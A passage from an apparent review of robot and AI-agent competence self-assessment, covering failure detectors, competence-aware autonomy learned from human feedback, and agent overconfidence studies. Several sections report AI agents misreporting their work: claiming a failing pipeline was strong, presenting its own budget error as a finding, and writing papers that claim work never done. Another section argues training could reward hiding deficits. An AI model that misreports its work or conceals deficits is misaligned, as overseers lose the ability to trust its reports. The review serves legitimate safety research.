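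The prediction depends on the proposed action. When Liu and colleagues replaced that action with one from a different run of the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67. The complete system averaged 0.80 both in four simulated settings and on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. Predicting the outcome added about 14 milliseconds to the policy's computing time.

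ReAP's main advantage is that it warns earlier. FIPER was slightly more accurate in three of the four simulated settings, but its alarms came later. Counting a missed failure as 100%, FIPER's alarms came on average 60% of the way through a failed run, compared with 41% for ReAP. The real robot carried on after the alarms, so the experiment doesn't show how many failures a warning at that point would have prevented.

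Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. SAFE's better version reached a balanced accuracy of 0.78–0.82 when Park and colleagues tested it, but 0.69 when Liu and colleagues tested it with the same policy on the same set of simulated tasks. A difference of a few points between two new detectors is therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless the same team tested both.

### Learning where vision goes wrong

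An alarm from one of these detectors warns the operator that a run will probably fail but does not identify the cause. The operator may need to choose another route, clean a lens or take the controls, depending on which part is failing.

A system can locate the fault by comparing sources of information that should agree. If a robot's wheels spin on loose rubble, for example, the wheel sensors register movement while the camera image hardly changes, so one of the two must be misleading. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) uses such contradictions as training data. As the robot drives, its software compares results across sensors, times and places, and records where the vision system was wrong. A neural network then learns to predict the size of the error from the raw sensor data. No human has to label anything, and the robot can keep learning in the place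 where it works.

After this training, the robot can predict an error from the image. A pair of cameras judges distance by matching the same point in both images, which works badly on a surface without texture. A robot that has learned this can discount its distance estimate in front of a bare wall and use another source. A novelty detector wouldn't help if the robot had seen many bare walls, because the wall would be familiar even though the estimate was poor.

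Rabiee and Biswas applied the method to distance estimation and to a system that builds a map from camera images while tracking the robot's position on it. In tests with data from real robots, using the predictions significantly reduced errors in the robot's estimate of its position. Standard formulas tend to underestimate such uncertainty because they don't account for the software matching the wrong points.

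The method works only if one source is right when the other is wrong. If dust blocks every sensor in a stairwell, or two sensors make the same mistake, comparing them will not reveal the failure.

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) extends this idea by passing the predicted vision errors to another model, which estimates the probability of several kinds of navigation failure. The robot can then use these estimates when it plans a route. AMRL's *Introspective Autonomy*, a joint project of the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, combines this work with requests for human help, in which the robot would give evidence for its level of confidence.

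### Checking the designers' assumptions

Designers build a robot on assumptions, such as that its sensor readings are steady or that a wall stays where it is. *Assumption-alignment tracking* checks during the mission whether they still hold. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, introduced the method at Brigham Young University, and Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, describe it in three phases:

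1. The designers list the assumptions behind the robot's decision-making software and write a small check for each. Some concern what goes into the software, such as sensors, motors and surroundings. Others concern what comes out, for instance whether the map shows a fixed object in the same place each time. Further checks measure progress on the task.
2. During the task, the robot runs the checks repeatedly and combines the results into a list of numbers.
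3. The software looks up the past situations with the most similar lists and uses what happened then to correct the robot's normal forecast.

Suppose the rescue robot would normally need 60 seconds to reach a stairwell. Its checks now detect a slipping track and an unstable map, and in the most similar past situations the robot took on average 45 seconds longer than expected. The software adds this delay to the forecast and compares the total, 105 seconds, with the time limit.

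Cao and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots navigating and a real robot arranging coloured blocks in order. They report accurate predictions, including in trials where they changed the surroundings or the robot's hardware partway through. The operator can also see which assumption has failed, because each check has a known meaning. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023), a follow-up, adds a second assessment that estimates whether the first is correct.

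The method suits software whose parts the designers understand. A vision-language-action model learns most of its behaviour from data, so nobody can list everything it relies on. Some assumptions about its setup are still easy to check. Such models can perform badly when a camera moves, so checking that each camera is still in its usual position would take little effort and probably be worthwhile.

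Even for conventional software, designers cannot list every assumption the system relies on. Israelsen and colleagues note that a sophisticated system can rest on an enormous number of assumptions, and that designers have difficulty identifying and testing them all. Cao and colleagues add that writing checks for these assumptions takes effort that designers could have spent improving the robot's performance.

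## How can a system learn its limits from human interventions?

A system can learn its limits by recording when a human approves, refuses or overrides its actions, and using the records to predict how the human will respond in similar situations. If the operator takes the controls whenever the rescue robot approaches loose slabs, the robot can learn to request help before it reaches the next ones. Neither the robot nor its designers have to work out in advance what makes slabs dangerous.

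*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) introduced the *competence-aware system*, the most detailed version of this idea. Connor Basich and Shlomo Zilberstein's group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst also produced most of the later work, including *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), an extended version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The group points out that a human may react to something the robot's sensors can't register, such as black ice on a pavement. The robot can then stay within a limit even when it can't detect the reason for it.

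### Three models and four levels

A competence-aware system plans with three models:

- The *domain model* describes the possible situations, the actions available in each, what those actions will probably lead to and what they cost.
- The *autonomy model* lists the levels of autonomy and specifies which of them the system may use for each action in each situation.
- The *human feedback model* predicts how the human will respond, how much effort each kind of help costs them, and what happens when they take over.

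Designers supply the domain model. The system knows little about the human's responses at first and estimates them from experience.

A competence-aware system chooses an action and a level of autonomy together, such as opening a door with prior approval, whereas an ordinary planner chooses only the action. Because the competence-aware system counts human effort against a route, it may take a longer route that needs no help.

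The autonomy model also specifies which levels of autonomy are permitted. For example, it can rule out driving autonomously in a school zone or handing control to a drowsy driver. Some limits are permanent and others are provisional, so the system can gain more autonomy later. The planner considers only permitted levels, so a low cost can never outweigh a prohibition. This avoids the problem with the weighted function in the 2021 German white paper, where high scores on other factors could offset a ban.

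The human can send four signals: approval, disapproval, override, or none, which means letting the system continue. The level determines which signals are possible and who affects the outcome. In the table, s′ is a possible next situation, and these symbols stand for probabilities:

- T(s′): the system's own action leads to s′
- τ(s′): the human, having taken control, brings the system to s′
- λ(signal): the human gives that signal
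- stay(s′): 1 if s′ is the current situation and 0 otherwise

The last column gives an invented example. A robot gets through a certain door in 80% of its own attempts, a human always gets it through, and the human objects to 30% of its attempts.

| Level | What happens | Probability of reaching s′ | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Manual control | The human carries out the action | τ(s′) | 100% |
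| 1. Approval first | The system asks, and acts only if the human approves | λ(approval) × T(s′) + λ(disapproval) × stay(s′) | 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% |
| 2. Supervised | The system acts while the human watches | λ(none) × T(s′) + λ(override) × τ(s′) | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 86% |
| 3. Unsupervised | The system acts alone | T(s′) | 80% |

These are the 2020 rules. In the 2022 version, an approved action runs under supervision, and a human who happens to be present can also override an unsupervised action.

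### Competence as the cheapest level

Basich and colleagues define competence differently from the German group. For them it is a level of autonomy, namely the one with the lowest expected cost if the system knew exactly how the human would respond:

competence(s, a) = the level l that minimises q(s, a, l), given the human's true feedback

Here q is the expected total cost of taking action a in situation s at level l and then finishing the mission in the best way. It includes the cost of the action, the cost of operating at that level and the cost to the human.

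The lowest-cost level is usually the highest one the human would allow, but supervising an action that the human keeps interrupting can cost more than doing it manually from the start. The group prefers this definition partly because it avoids an arbitrary pass mark, such as a 90% success rate.

Someone still has to choose the costs, and the choice matters a great deal. In one of the 2022 driving simulations, manual control costs the human 10 units, supervision costs 1, and each override adds 10. If the human overrides a share p of attempts, the average cost of a supervised attempt is 1 + 10p, which stays below 10 until p reaches 0.9. "Competence" in this sense therefore doesn't mean that the system usually succeeds, since a car whose driver overrides it in eight out of ten attempts at a manoeuvre would still do better, by this measure, to keep trying under supervision than to hand over at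 the start.

Unsupervised operation places no burden on the human in the same simulation, so the planner will choose it wherever the domain model predicts success. If that prediction is wrong, only the list of permitted levels prevents the system from operating unsupervised.

### Asking before trying a higher level

Learning systems often improve by trying something new and observing the result, which is dangerous if the new thing is driving without supervision. Basich and colleagues therefore use *gated exploration*:

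1. For a given situation and action, the system picks its current level or a neighbouring one at random, favouring levels that it expects to be cheaper.
2. If it already has permission to use that level, it can try it.
3. If it doesn't, it asks the human.
4. If the human agrees, the system adds the level to its permissions for that action in that situation. If the human refuses, nothing changes.

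Suppose a car may overtake parked trucks only under supervision, but its driver almost never intervenes in daylight and light traffic. The car can request permission to overtake unsupervised in those conditions. If the driver agrees, the permission also applies on later occasions, so the driver doesn't have to approve every change in the level of autonomy. This takes less attention than the German proposal, in which the human chooses the level each time.

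The 2022 paper proves that gated exploration preserves what it calls *level-safety*. If the initial permissions include only levels that the human would allow, later permissions will too. But the system is only as safe as the human's decisions, because a level counts as safe if the human would allow it, whatever happens when the system uses it.

### The convergence theorem

Basich and colleagues prove that a competence-aware system will eventually use the cheapest level in every situation, however wrong its first guesses about the human were. The theorem has four main conditions:

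- The human gives the same response to the same request, apart from rare errors.
- The probabilities of the human's responses don't change over time.
- The system keeps encountering every combination of situation and action.
- The system can reach the best level from its starting level in steps that the human would allow.

The proof relies on the law of large numbers. With enough signals, the recorded frequencies approach the human's true response rates, so the system can calculate which level is optimal. Gated exploration gives the system some chance of reaching that level. It stops exploring once further signals would no longer change its choice.

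The last condition can fail even when the human's opinion of the system is reasonable. A driver might accept a car that overtakes without supervision but refuse to supervise one, because watching without steering is stressful. A car that starts with manual control and prior approval would then never reach the unsupervised level, because it has to pass through supervision first.

The theorem also sets no limit on how long learning takes, and it assumes that the system's abilities stay the same. For a robot whose wheels wear out or whose software changes, the best level of autonomy can change while the system is still learning the old one. Basich and colleagues proposed future work on learning faster after such changes.

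### Tests in simulation

The 2020 experiments used simulated machines and humans. In one, a delivery robot crossed a campus with doors and pedestrian crossings. It could see the colour of a door, but the meaning of the colours differed between buildings. Some crossings had poor visibility, but the robot's model didn't include visibility. At each obstacle, the robot could initially act only under manual control or with prior approval, while elsewhere it could drive unsupervised.

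With a fixed start and destination, the share of actions at each level changed as follows (in per cent):

| Level | First episode | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 12.5 | 25 | 18.2 | 12.5 |
| Approval first | 45.8 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsupervised | 41.7 | 12.5 | 81.8 | 87.5 |

At episode 25 the robot was trying out supervised operation and did less alone than at the start. Its expected costs also rose in the early episodes. By episode 150, after about 275 signals, it had stopped asking for approval and used the best autonomy level in almost all the situations it could still encounter on its route. The share of manual control was the same at the end as at the beginning, so the robot had learned which obstacles it still needed a human for and no longer asked about the others.

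The robot would have chosen the best level about 90% of the time across the whole campus, including places it no longer visited. Changing the start and destination at random slowed the learning but prepared the robot for new errands. With these changes, the figure reached about 95% by episode 150 and nearly 100% by episode 450, after about 375 signals.

In the other 2020 experiment, a car was stuck behind an obstacle on a road with one lane in each direction. To pass, it had to edge into the oncoming lane, where it might meet traffic, while a car behind might fill the gap it had left. Before entering the oncoming lane, the car could use manual control or ask for approval. Once in that lane, it could use manual control or supervision but not ask for approval, because stopping to wait for an answer would be dangerous. The researchers also restricted how far the car could generalise, so approval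 to edge out when an oncoming car was far away didn't count as approval at any other distance.

The car reached the best level in almost 90% of situations with fewer than 60 signals, most of them in the first 20 episodes, and learned to pass without supervision. In the 2022 version, which had stricter exploration rules, it needed just over 100 signals to choose correctly in every situation it could reach.

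The 2022 paper also simulated a car driving around Amherst, with humans who responded consistently 80%, 90% or 100% of the time. All three versions learned the best levels for the situations they could reach, but the least consistent human had to give about twice as many signals. The cars also learned to avoid the town centre, where pedestrians and blocked views made help more likely.

A few hundred signals is reasonable for a delivery robot that works on the same campus every day, but a rescue robot may spend only a few hours in a collapsed building that nobody will search again. It would have to learn most of its limits in training and rely on the operator during the mission responding like the people who trained it.

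### When the human misjudges the system

The main objection to this approach is that it measures what is most efficient for the human and machine together, which may differ from what the machine can do. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that the system is "only as competent as the human authority believes it to be". The theorem guarantees only that the system's level of autonomy will match the human's judgment, so the system will settle at too low a level if the human underrates it and can settle at too high a level if the human overrates it.

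Overrating is the more serious error because it is harder to correct. In the 2020 model, the human sends signals only at the approval and supervised levels. Once the simulated car had learned to pass obstacles unsupervised, it received no further information from the human. If its camera later became dirty, this method would not lower its autonomy level. The 2022 version also allows overrides at the unsupervised level, but only if somebody is there to intervene.

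Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested how well people's corrections reflect a robot's mistakes. Sixty people each supervised a real robot arm through 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half of the participants and 25% for the other half. Participants believed the arm was learning from them, but it was following a fixed script.

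| | Good robot | Poor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 2.8% | 11.3% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The researchers had expected people to trust the good robot and leave it alone. They suggest that people instead hold a good robot to a higher standard and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. For a system that learns from corrections, both errors reduce the apparent difference between good and poor performance, because missed corrections make a poor robot look better than it is and unnecessary ones make a good robot look worse.

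The error rates are modest, and the simulated car coped with a human who was inconsistent 20% of the time. But unlike random errors, errors that depend on how good the robot seems do not average out over many signals. These errors also make the human's responses change as the robot improves, which violates the theorem's second condition.

Explicit approval isn't necessarily more reliable. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on permissions for software agents, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

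Basich and colleagues reply that people's judgement should improve as they watch the system work. They suggest a training period before deployment and standard criteria for approving or overriding the system. In their Amherst simulation, one simulated human started with 60% consistency and improved by ten percentage points per episode, and the car learned about as fast as it did with a human who was consistent from the start. This shows that early inconsistency does little harm if the human soon becomes reliable. However, the simulation assumes this improvement, which real supervisors would have to achieve.

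### Finding out what the human is reacting to

Sometimes the human's feedback is correct but the system can't interpret it. Suppose a robot can open light doors but not heavy ones, and its model represents both only as "closed door". A human who lets it open every light door and no heavy ones may appear to be choosing at random, approving 50% of the time. The robot then learns to ask for help at all doors.

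Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, use this apparent randomness to find out what the model lacks:

1. The software looks for a situation that it has met often, at least 30 times in the experiments, but in which it still can't predict the human's response.
2. It searches its unused sensor data for features that correlate with the responses, such as the size of the door.
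3. It retrains its prediction of the human with the most promising feature added.
4. If the new prediction is clearly better on data it held back, it keeps the feature.

After the robot adds door size, it predicts 100% approval for light doors and 100% disapproval for heavy ones. The human does no extra work, because the software reuses old signals.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated campus where misleading features correlated closely with the real causes. In one building, door colour correlated perfectly with door size. With random errands, the improved robot chose the best level in nearly 100% of situations, while the standard version gained only a few percentage points. On a fixed route, the standard version stayed below 40% even in the situations it had visited, more than 40 points behind the improved one. But the improved robot never learned what mattered at crossings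 on that route, because it used only one crossing and had nothing to compare it with.

Real drivers are harder to predict. The 2022 paper analysed when two safety drivers braked or accelerated to override a prototype car. For each driver, it compared three types of override with eleven features in the car's model. Only two of the 66 correlations were stronger than 0.4, and the two drivers reacted to different things. A model of one driver would therefore predict the other poorly, and the car's model probably lacked much of what they were reacting to.

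Adding features helps the system predict what the human will do, but doesn't correct the human's opinion of the system. The 2022 paper gives the example of a driver who takes over from a car that is waiting safely behind an obstacle, because the driver feels pressured by the cars queuing behind. Once the car includes the queue in its model, it can predict the override accurately and hand over in advance. The car has then learned to hand over when the driver is likely to be embarrassed, even though it can wait as safely as before.

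Timing can also mislead the system. A driver may brake because of what they expect the car to do in a few seconds, but the basic model links the override to what the car is doing now. *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, a 2023 dissertation, proposes an extension for such signals.

### More than one operator

The original model has a single human who can always rescue the system. *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) replaces this human with several operators whose skill, tiredness, workload or connection can change. The system learns the best level of autonomy for each operator in each condition, and can plan its route according to who is likely to be available.

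In their example, a robot can reach a valuable destination only over ice. Expert operators can steer it across, but apprentices will probably steer it into the water. If experts and apprentices are equally common, a robot using the older model learns that human help on ice works about half the time, so it always goes to a less valuable destination. With the newer model, the robot crosses the ice when an expert is on duty.

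Mahmud and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that had to photograph four places, with an operator who also looked after other drones. After training, the new model used the best level in 100% of situations, compared with 78% for the older one. They also compared planning methods that already knew the best levels. The scores below are averages, and the total is the mission reward minus the cost of human help:

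| Method | Mission reward | Cost of human help | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator does everything | 263 | 241 | 22 |
| Picks the better performer, ignoring the cost of help | 286 | 178 | 107 |
| Competence-aware system | 260 | 144 | 116 |
| Contextual version | 213 | 24 | 188 |

The contextual version has the best total because it hardly uses the operator, but it has the lowest mission reward in the table. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an operator's time is worth compared with a good photograph. In a second simulation, with delivery vehicles, the contextual version had the lowest costs on all eight routes, and requests for help were about twice as frequent with the older model.

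This answers part of the objection, since the system no longer treats all human help as equally good. But it has to know each operator's condition, and the model assumes that the system can observe this fully. A control room can easily record who is on duty and who is busy, but it would be much harder to record that an operator overestimates the robot.

### Asking about competence directly

A robot can also ask a human whether it is competent, without waiting for an intervention. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, developed this method at the Dutch research organisation TNO for a robot that searches a building for people. The software measures the distance d between a neural network's internal representation of the camera image and that of the most similar place it has stored:

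P(known) = exp(−d² ÷ S²)

The researchers used a large collection of photographs of places to set the constant S so that a typical pair of similar places, such as a park and a forest, gives a probability of 0.5. At twice that distance, the probability falls to about 0.06. If the probability is too low, the robot asks the human whether it is competent in the current place and stores the answer. Otherwise, it reuses the stored answer for the most similar place.

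The researchers tested this on images a robot recorded while driving through an office building. The robot asked about its competence in a corridor, and a human confirmed it, because people there stood upright in plain view. The robot applied this answer to the other corridors without asking again. In a lab room it asked once more, and the human said the robot was not competent there, because chairs and desks hid people who were sitting down. When the robot repeated the route, it asked no questions.

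Two answers were enough here, whereas the delivery robot needed hundreds of signals. But each answer has much more influence, so a single human mistake could mislead the robot about every corridor. The method also assumes that similar-looking places are equally difficult. A corridor full of people sitting on the floor might still look like a corridor, even though the robot would miss many of them. The test included no user study, and the second pass followed the same route as the first.

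A second variant lets experts enter statements such as "not competent in nature" before the mission. The software combines visual similarity with the meaning of words, so it can apply this statement to a park.

### Judging help by its results

A more direct reply to the objection is to measure what happens after a human intervenes. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot that explores tunnels while a remote operator can suggest points for it to drive to. The software learns to predict how much progress the robot will make alone and how much it will make with help. It learns both predictions from the area the robot explored in past missions, so an intervention that achieved nothing counts as unhelpful, whatever the operator thought of it.

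These predictions help train a policy that decides at each moment whether to continue or ask for help. It learned from 134 simulated missions, with further interventions modelled on those of 27 novices and experts. The policy earns one point for progress and loses one for standing still. If it asks and the help leads to progress, it earns between 6 and 11 points. If it asks, receives no help and makes progress anyway, it loses one point because the request was unnecessary.

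Jiang and colleagues tested the policy in simulation and with people supervising a physical robot. They report that the policy made exploration more efficient, reduced unnecessary requests and supported novices better without making experts perform worse. Their comparison methods included a simple rule under which the robot asks for help when it stops making progress.

Explored area is a better measure of help than the operator's opinion, but it misses some useful interventions. An operator who stops the robot before it drives onto an unstable floor prevents an accident but may not increase the explored area, in which case the policy would count the intervention as a failure. The policy also covers only requests for help, so the system needs a separate check for permission.

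For software agents, *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) combines human corrections with safeguards against careless supervision. The agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. For it to move up a level, its correction rate must be low and below what it was three review periods earlier, and a human must explicitly authorise the change. The system lowers the level automatically if the correction rate rises too far or the input becomes too unfamiliar. The original competence-aware system has no such rule.

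Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, so they recommend occasionally testing reviewers with planted checks. A flaw in their promotion rule is that a skill that has never needed a correction can't be promoted, because its correction rate can't fall below zero. Their small proof of concept measured how the software detects and repairs a loss of quality, and didn't test the promotion rule.

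## Can a failing system judge its own competence?

A failing system can judge its own competence only if the fault leaves evidence that its self-assessment can still read. Most self-assessment methods use the system's own cameras, models or software, so the same fault may spoil both its actions and its judgement of them. As an argument, the objection runs:

1. A system assesses itself with some of the same sensors, data and models that it uses to act.
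2. When one of these shared parts fails, the fault affects the assessment as well as the actions.
3. The resulting assessment is too favourable.
4. The system is therefore confident when it is wrong, and doesn't ask for help.

Suppose the rescue robot's vision software mistakes a flooded pit for flat ground. The planner sends the robot straight across, and a simulation of the trip predicts success because it uses the same mistaken map.

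The first premise is true of most current designs. SAFE, for instance, looks for signs of failure in the internal state of the same network that controls the robot. Designers can change this by adding separate parts.

The second premise is weaker, because detecting a failure is often easier than doing the task. A cracked lens can ruin a robot's grasp, but it also puts the same line across every image, and software can check for that line without any skill at grasping. A robot that can't climb stairs can still measure that its height hasn't changed. The premise holds when noticing the problem takes the missing skill. For example, a robot that fails to recognise people covered in dust can't count the ones it has missed.

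The third premise can hold even if the fault doesn't raise the robot's confidence. If the fault lowers the robot's competence but leaves its confidence unchanged, that confidence is now too high.

### Faults with and without a trace

Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends largely on the fault:

| Fault | Trace in the robot's data | When the robot can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels spin on loose rubble | Wheel sensors and camera disagree about movement | At once |
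| Retraining has erased a skill | None in the images, but a practice run fails | Only if somebody arranges a practice run |
| Black ice on a pavement | None until the wheels slip | After the robot is on the ice |
| Software doesn't recognise a person covered in dust | None | Possibly never |

Better software can't help where there is no trace. Suppose 5% of pavements on a cold morning have black ice, and the camera image is equally likely with and without it. By Bayes' rule:

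P(ice | image) = P(image | ice) × P(ice) ÷ P(image) = P(ice) = 5%

The image doesn't change the probability, so the best possible estimate after looking is still 5%. To do better, the robot needs information from another source, such as a road-surface sensor or a weather report. Basich and colleagues give an obstacle hidden in dense fog as a similar case.

Some faults are easy to detect, but the system doesn't check for them. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on machine-learning research, describes a run in which the agent wrote that its pipeline was in a "strong state". The agent's average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the standard method. The agent made such statements after changing code or starting a job, without first running a comparison that would have exposed the problem.

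### How well AI models forecast their own success

The most direct recent evidence comes from studies of language model agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as repairing software. These agents can output a probability of success, whereas most robot policies output only movements. The studies' numerical results don't apply to robots, but the studies test the objection because the same model does the work and judges it.

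Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, at three points during it, and after reading the finished repair. This second agent could read the code but not run it. In the table, guessing would give a ROC-AUC of 0.5:

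| Model | Actual success | Forecast after reading the repair | ROC-AUC before the attempt | ROC-AUC after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The forecasts erred mostly toward overconfidence, which supports the third premise. For tasks that failed, 62% of forecasts put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while for tasks that succeeded, only 11% put it below 30%.

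Reading the finished repair didn't improve the forecasts and may have made them worse, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the forecast was 45% beforehand because the model might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After a plausible-looking but wrong repair, the forecast rose to 82%.

This study gave less support to the second premise. A standard review gave one faulty repair an 85% chance of being right. A review with instructions to look for bugs found that a later step discarded the newly added data, and gave the repair a 25% chance. The evidence was in the code both times, but the reviewer had to be told to look for it. That instruction doesn't always help. With GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered forecasts by 11 points on good repairs and 12 on bad ones, so the reviewer got no better at telling them apart.

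A team can correct uniform overconfidence fairly easily by fitting a curve that converts stated forecasts into observed success rates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this cut the average calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The curve can't improve how the forecasts rank the repairs, though, and with a ROC-AUC of 0.58, most corrected forecasts would be somewhere near 35%. An operator would learn how far to trust the model in general but very little about which repair to check.

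Other studies find the same overconfidence in different settings. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read each command-line task and predicted their results before starting. The best-calibrated model, GLM-5.2, overestimated its results by 13 to 15 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so by 38 to 41 points. Every model lowered its predictions on the harder of two task sets, but by less than its results fell.

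Experiencing failure doesn't reliably correct overconfidence either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine coding contracts in a row, each paying a dollar for success and costing a dollar for failure. Each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could complete. Every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract, even though it could see its earlier results. But some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to turn down more contracts and earned more as a result.

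### Forecasts in the middle of a task

For competence analysis during a mission, forecasts made partway through matter most. Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for a new forecast after every step of 500 software repair tasks. Only four models distinguished success from failure significantly better at the end than at the first step, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

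Kaddour and colleagues found instead that confidence fell during the work. For Claude Opus 4.5, this happened on 97% of tasks. Confidence fell by similar amounts on successes and failures, so the drop was hardly any use as a warning. Three quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5 put its chance of success at 17% on average, but it succeeded on 27% of tasks.

The problem is clearest in longer tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran five open-weight models on 646 research questions, eight times each, with up to 80 searches and page visits per run. Each model stated its confidence at every step. The confidence stated at the end separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the model's word probabilities exceeded 0.60, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was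 90% complete. Combining the measures didn't help.

Li and colleagues attribute this largely to changes of direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained at least one change, with an average of 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search means little if it later drops that line. A robot arm that has knocked over a cup, or a rover in a narrow passage, can't start over as easily, so evidence from the middle of a run is probably more useful for robots than for search agents. That would fit the better results of the robot failure detectors, although in SAFECAST's tests those results weakened when conditions changed.

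Training can improve the forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small language model on recorded text games, household tasks described in text, and simulated online shopping. The training rewarded confidence that matched the run's eventual outcome. ROC-AUC rose from near 0.5 to between 0.68 and 0.85. On the text games and household tasks, a formula using only the step number and output length did better than the trained model, because longer runs tend to fail. With step number and output length controlled for, the trained model still scored 0.63 to 0.81, while the untrained model scored about 0.5.

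In live tests on household tasks, the trained agent could tell from the first step which tasks it would probably fail. It was much worse at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. Predicting which tasks will fail can help a team choose missions, but a robot already on a mission needs to judge whether its current attempt is going well.

### When a system grades its own work

AI models that judge answers can favour their own, though this isn't always a fault. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) raises the possibility that a strong model prefers its own answers because they really are better. Not all models show this preference. Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own repairs 23 points higher than another model's, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident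 about both sets of repairs, so self-preference can't be the main cause of overconfidence.

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard the group expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the amount of text they could produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs returned no answer, and GPT-6 Astra reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The missing answers were visible in the data, but whatever led GPT-6 Astra to choose that budget also kept it from recognizing them as the result of a mistake.

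### Does training reward silence?

A system might also fail to report a deficit because its training made reporting unprofitable. Suppose a robot earns R points for finishing a task and loses F points for failing, while a request for help costs it a points. If its chance of success is p, carrying on is worth pR − (1 − p)F on average, and asking is worth −a. It does better to ask when:

p < (F − a) ÷ (R + F)

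With R = 1, F = 4 and a = 0.5, the robot should ask whenever its chance of success is below 70%. If designers reward finishing but forget to penalise failure, F is 0, the right-hand side is negative, and the robot should never ask, however low its chance of success. Training the policy to increase reward would then tend to make the robot ask less often.

Direct evidence that this happens is missing, because none of these studies trained a robot or an agent to finish tasks and then measured whether it had learned to hide a deficit it could detect. Hathidara reports a partial result. On the shopping tasks, ROC-AUC was 0.56 after training without a reward for accurate confidence and 0.82 to 0.88 after training with one. But without that reward, the training mainly rewarded copying recorded actions, and a near-chance forecast can be uninformative without concealing anything.

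Agents do misreport their work. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon University test in which nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open scientific problems. About 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check, mostly because they reported things the systems hadn't done. Some gave figures that contradicted the systems' own logs, and in 21 cases the system had narrowed the task without saying so. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers but was also a contestant, and it had the most clean papers, so the ranking deserves some suspicion. The test doesn't show whether training for completion caused the misreporting, though we would expect misreporting if the incentive argument is right.

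The contract experiment suggests instead that the models' overconfidence was mistaken rather than deceptive, at least in that setting. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given the forecasts they stated. A model that stated a high chance of success but expected to fail would have declined the contract and kept its dollar.

Designers can reward accurate forecasts separately from finishing the task. Hathidara's main reward is 1 minus the Brier score of each forecast. If the true chance of success is 30%, stating 30% earns 0.79 on average and stating 90% earns only 0.43. This removes the incentive to exaggerate as long as nothing else depends on the stated confidence. If stating low confidence also makes the system lose its autonomy, and with it the reward for finishing, the two rewards conflict.

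### Monitors built from separate parts

The obvious reply to the objection is to deny its first premise by giving the assessment its own sensors or its own model. How much this helps depends on how many faults the two still share. Suppose a policy fails on 5% of runs and a separate monitor misses a fifth of those failures:

- If the misses are independent of the cause, 1% of all runs fail silently.
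- If a quarter of the failures come from a shared fault that blinds the monitor completely, 1.25% of runs fail silently for that reason and another 0.75% in the ordinary way, for a total of 2%.
- If engineers then improve the monitor so that it misses only 2% of the other failures, the total is still about 1.3%.

Past a certain point, then, it pays more to remove a shared fault than to improve the monitor.

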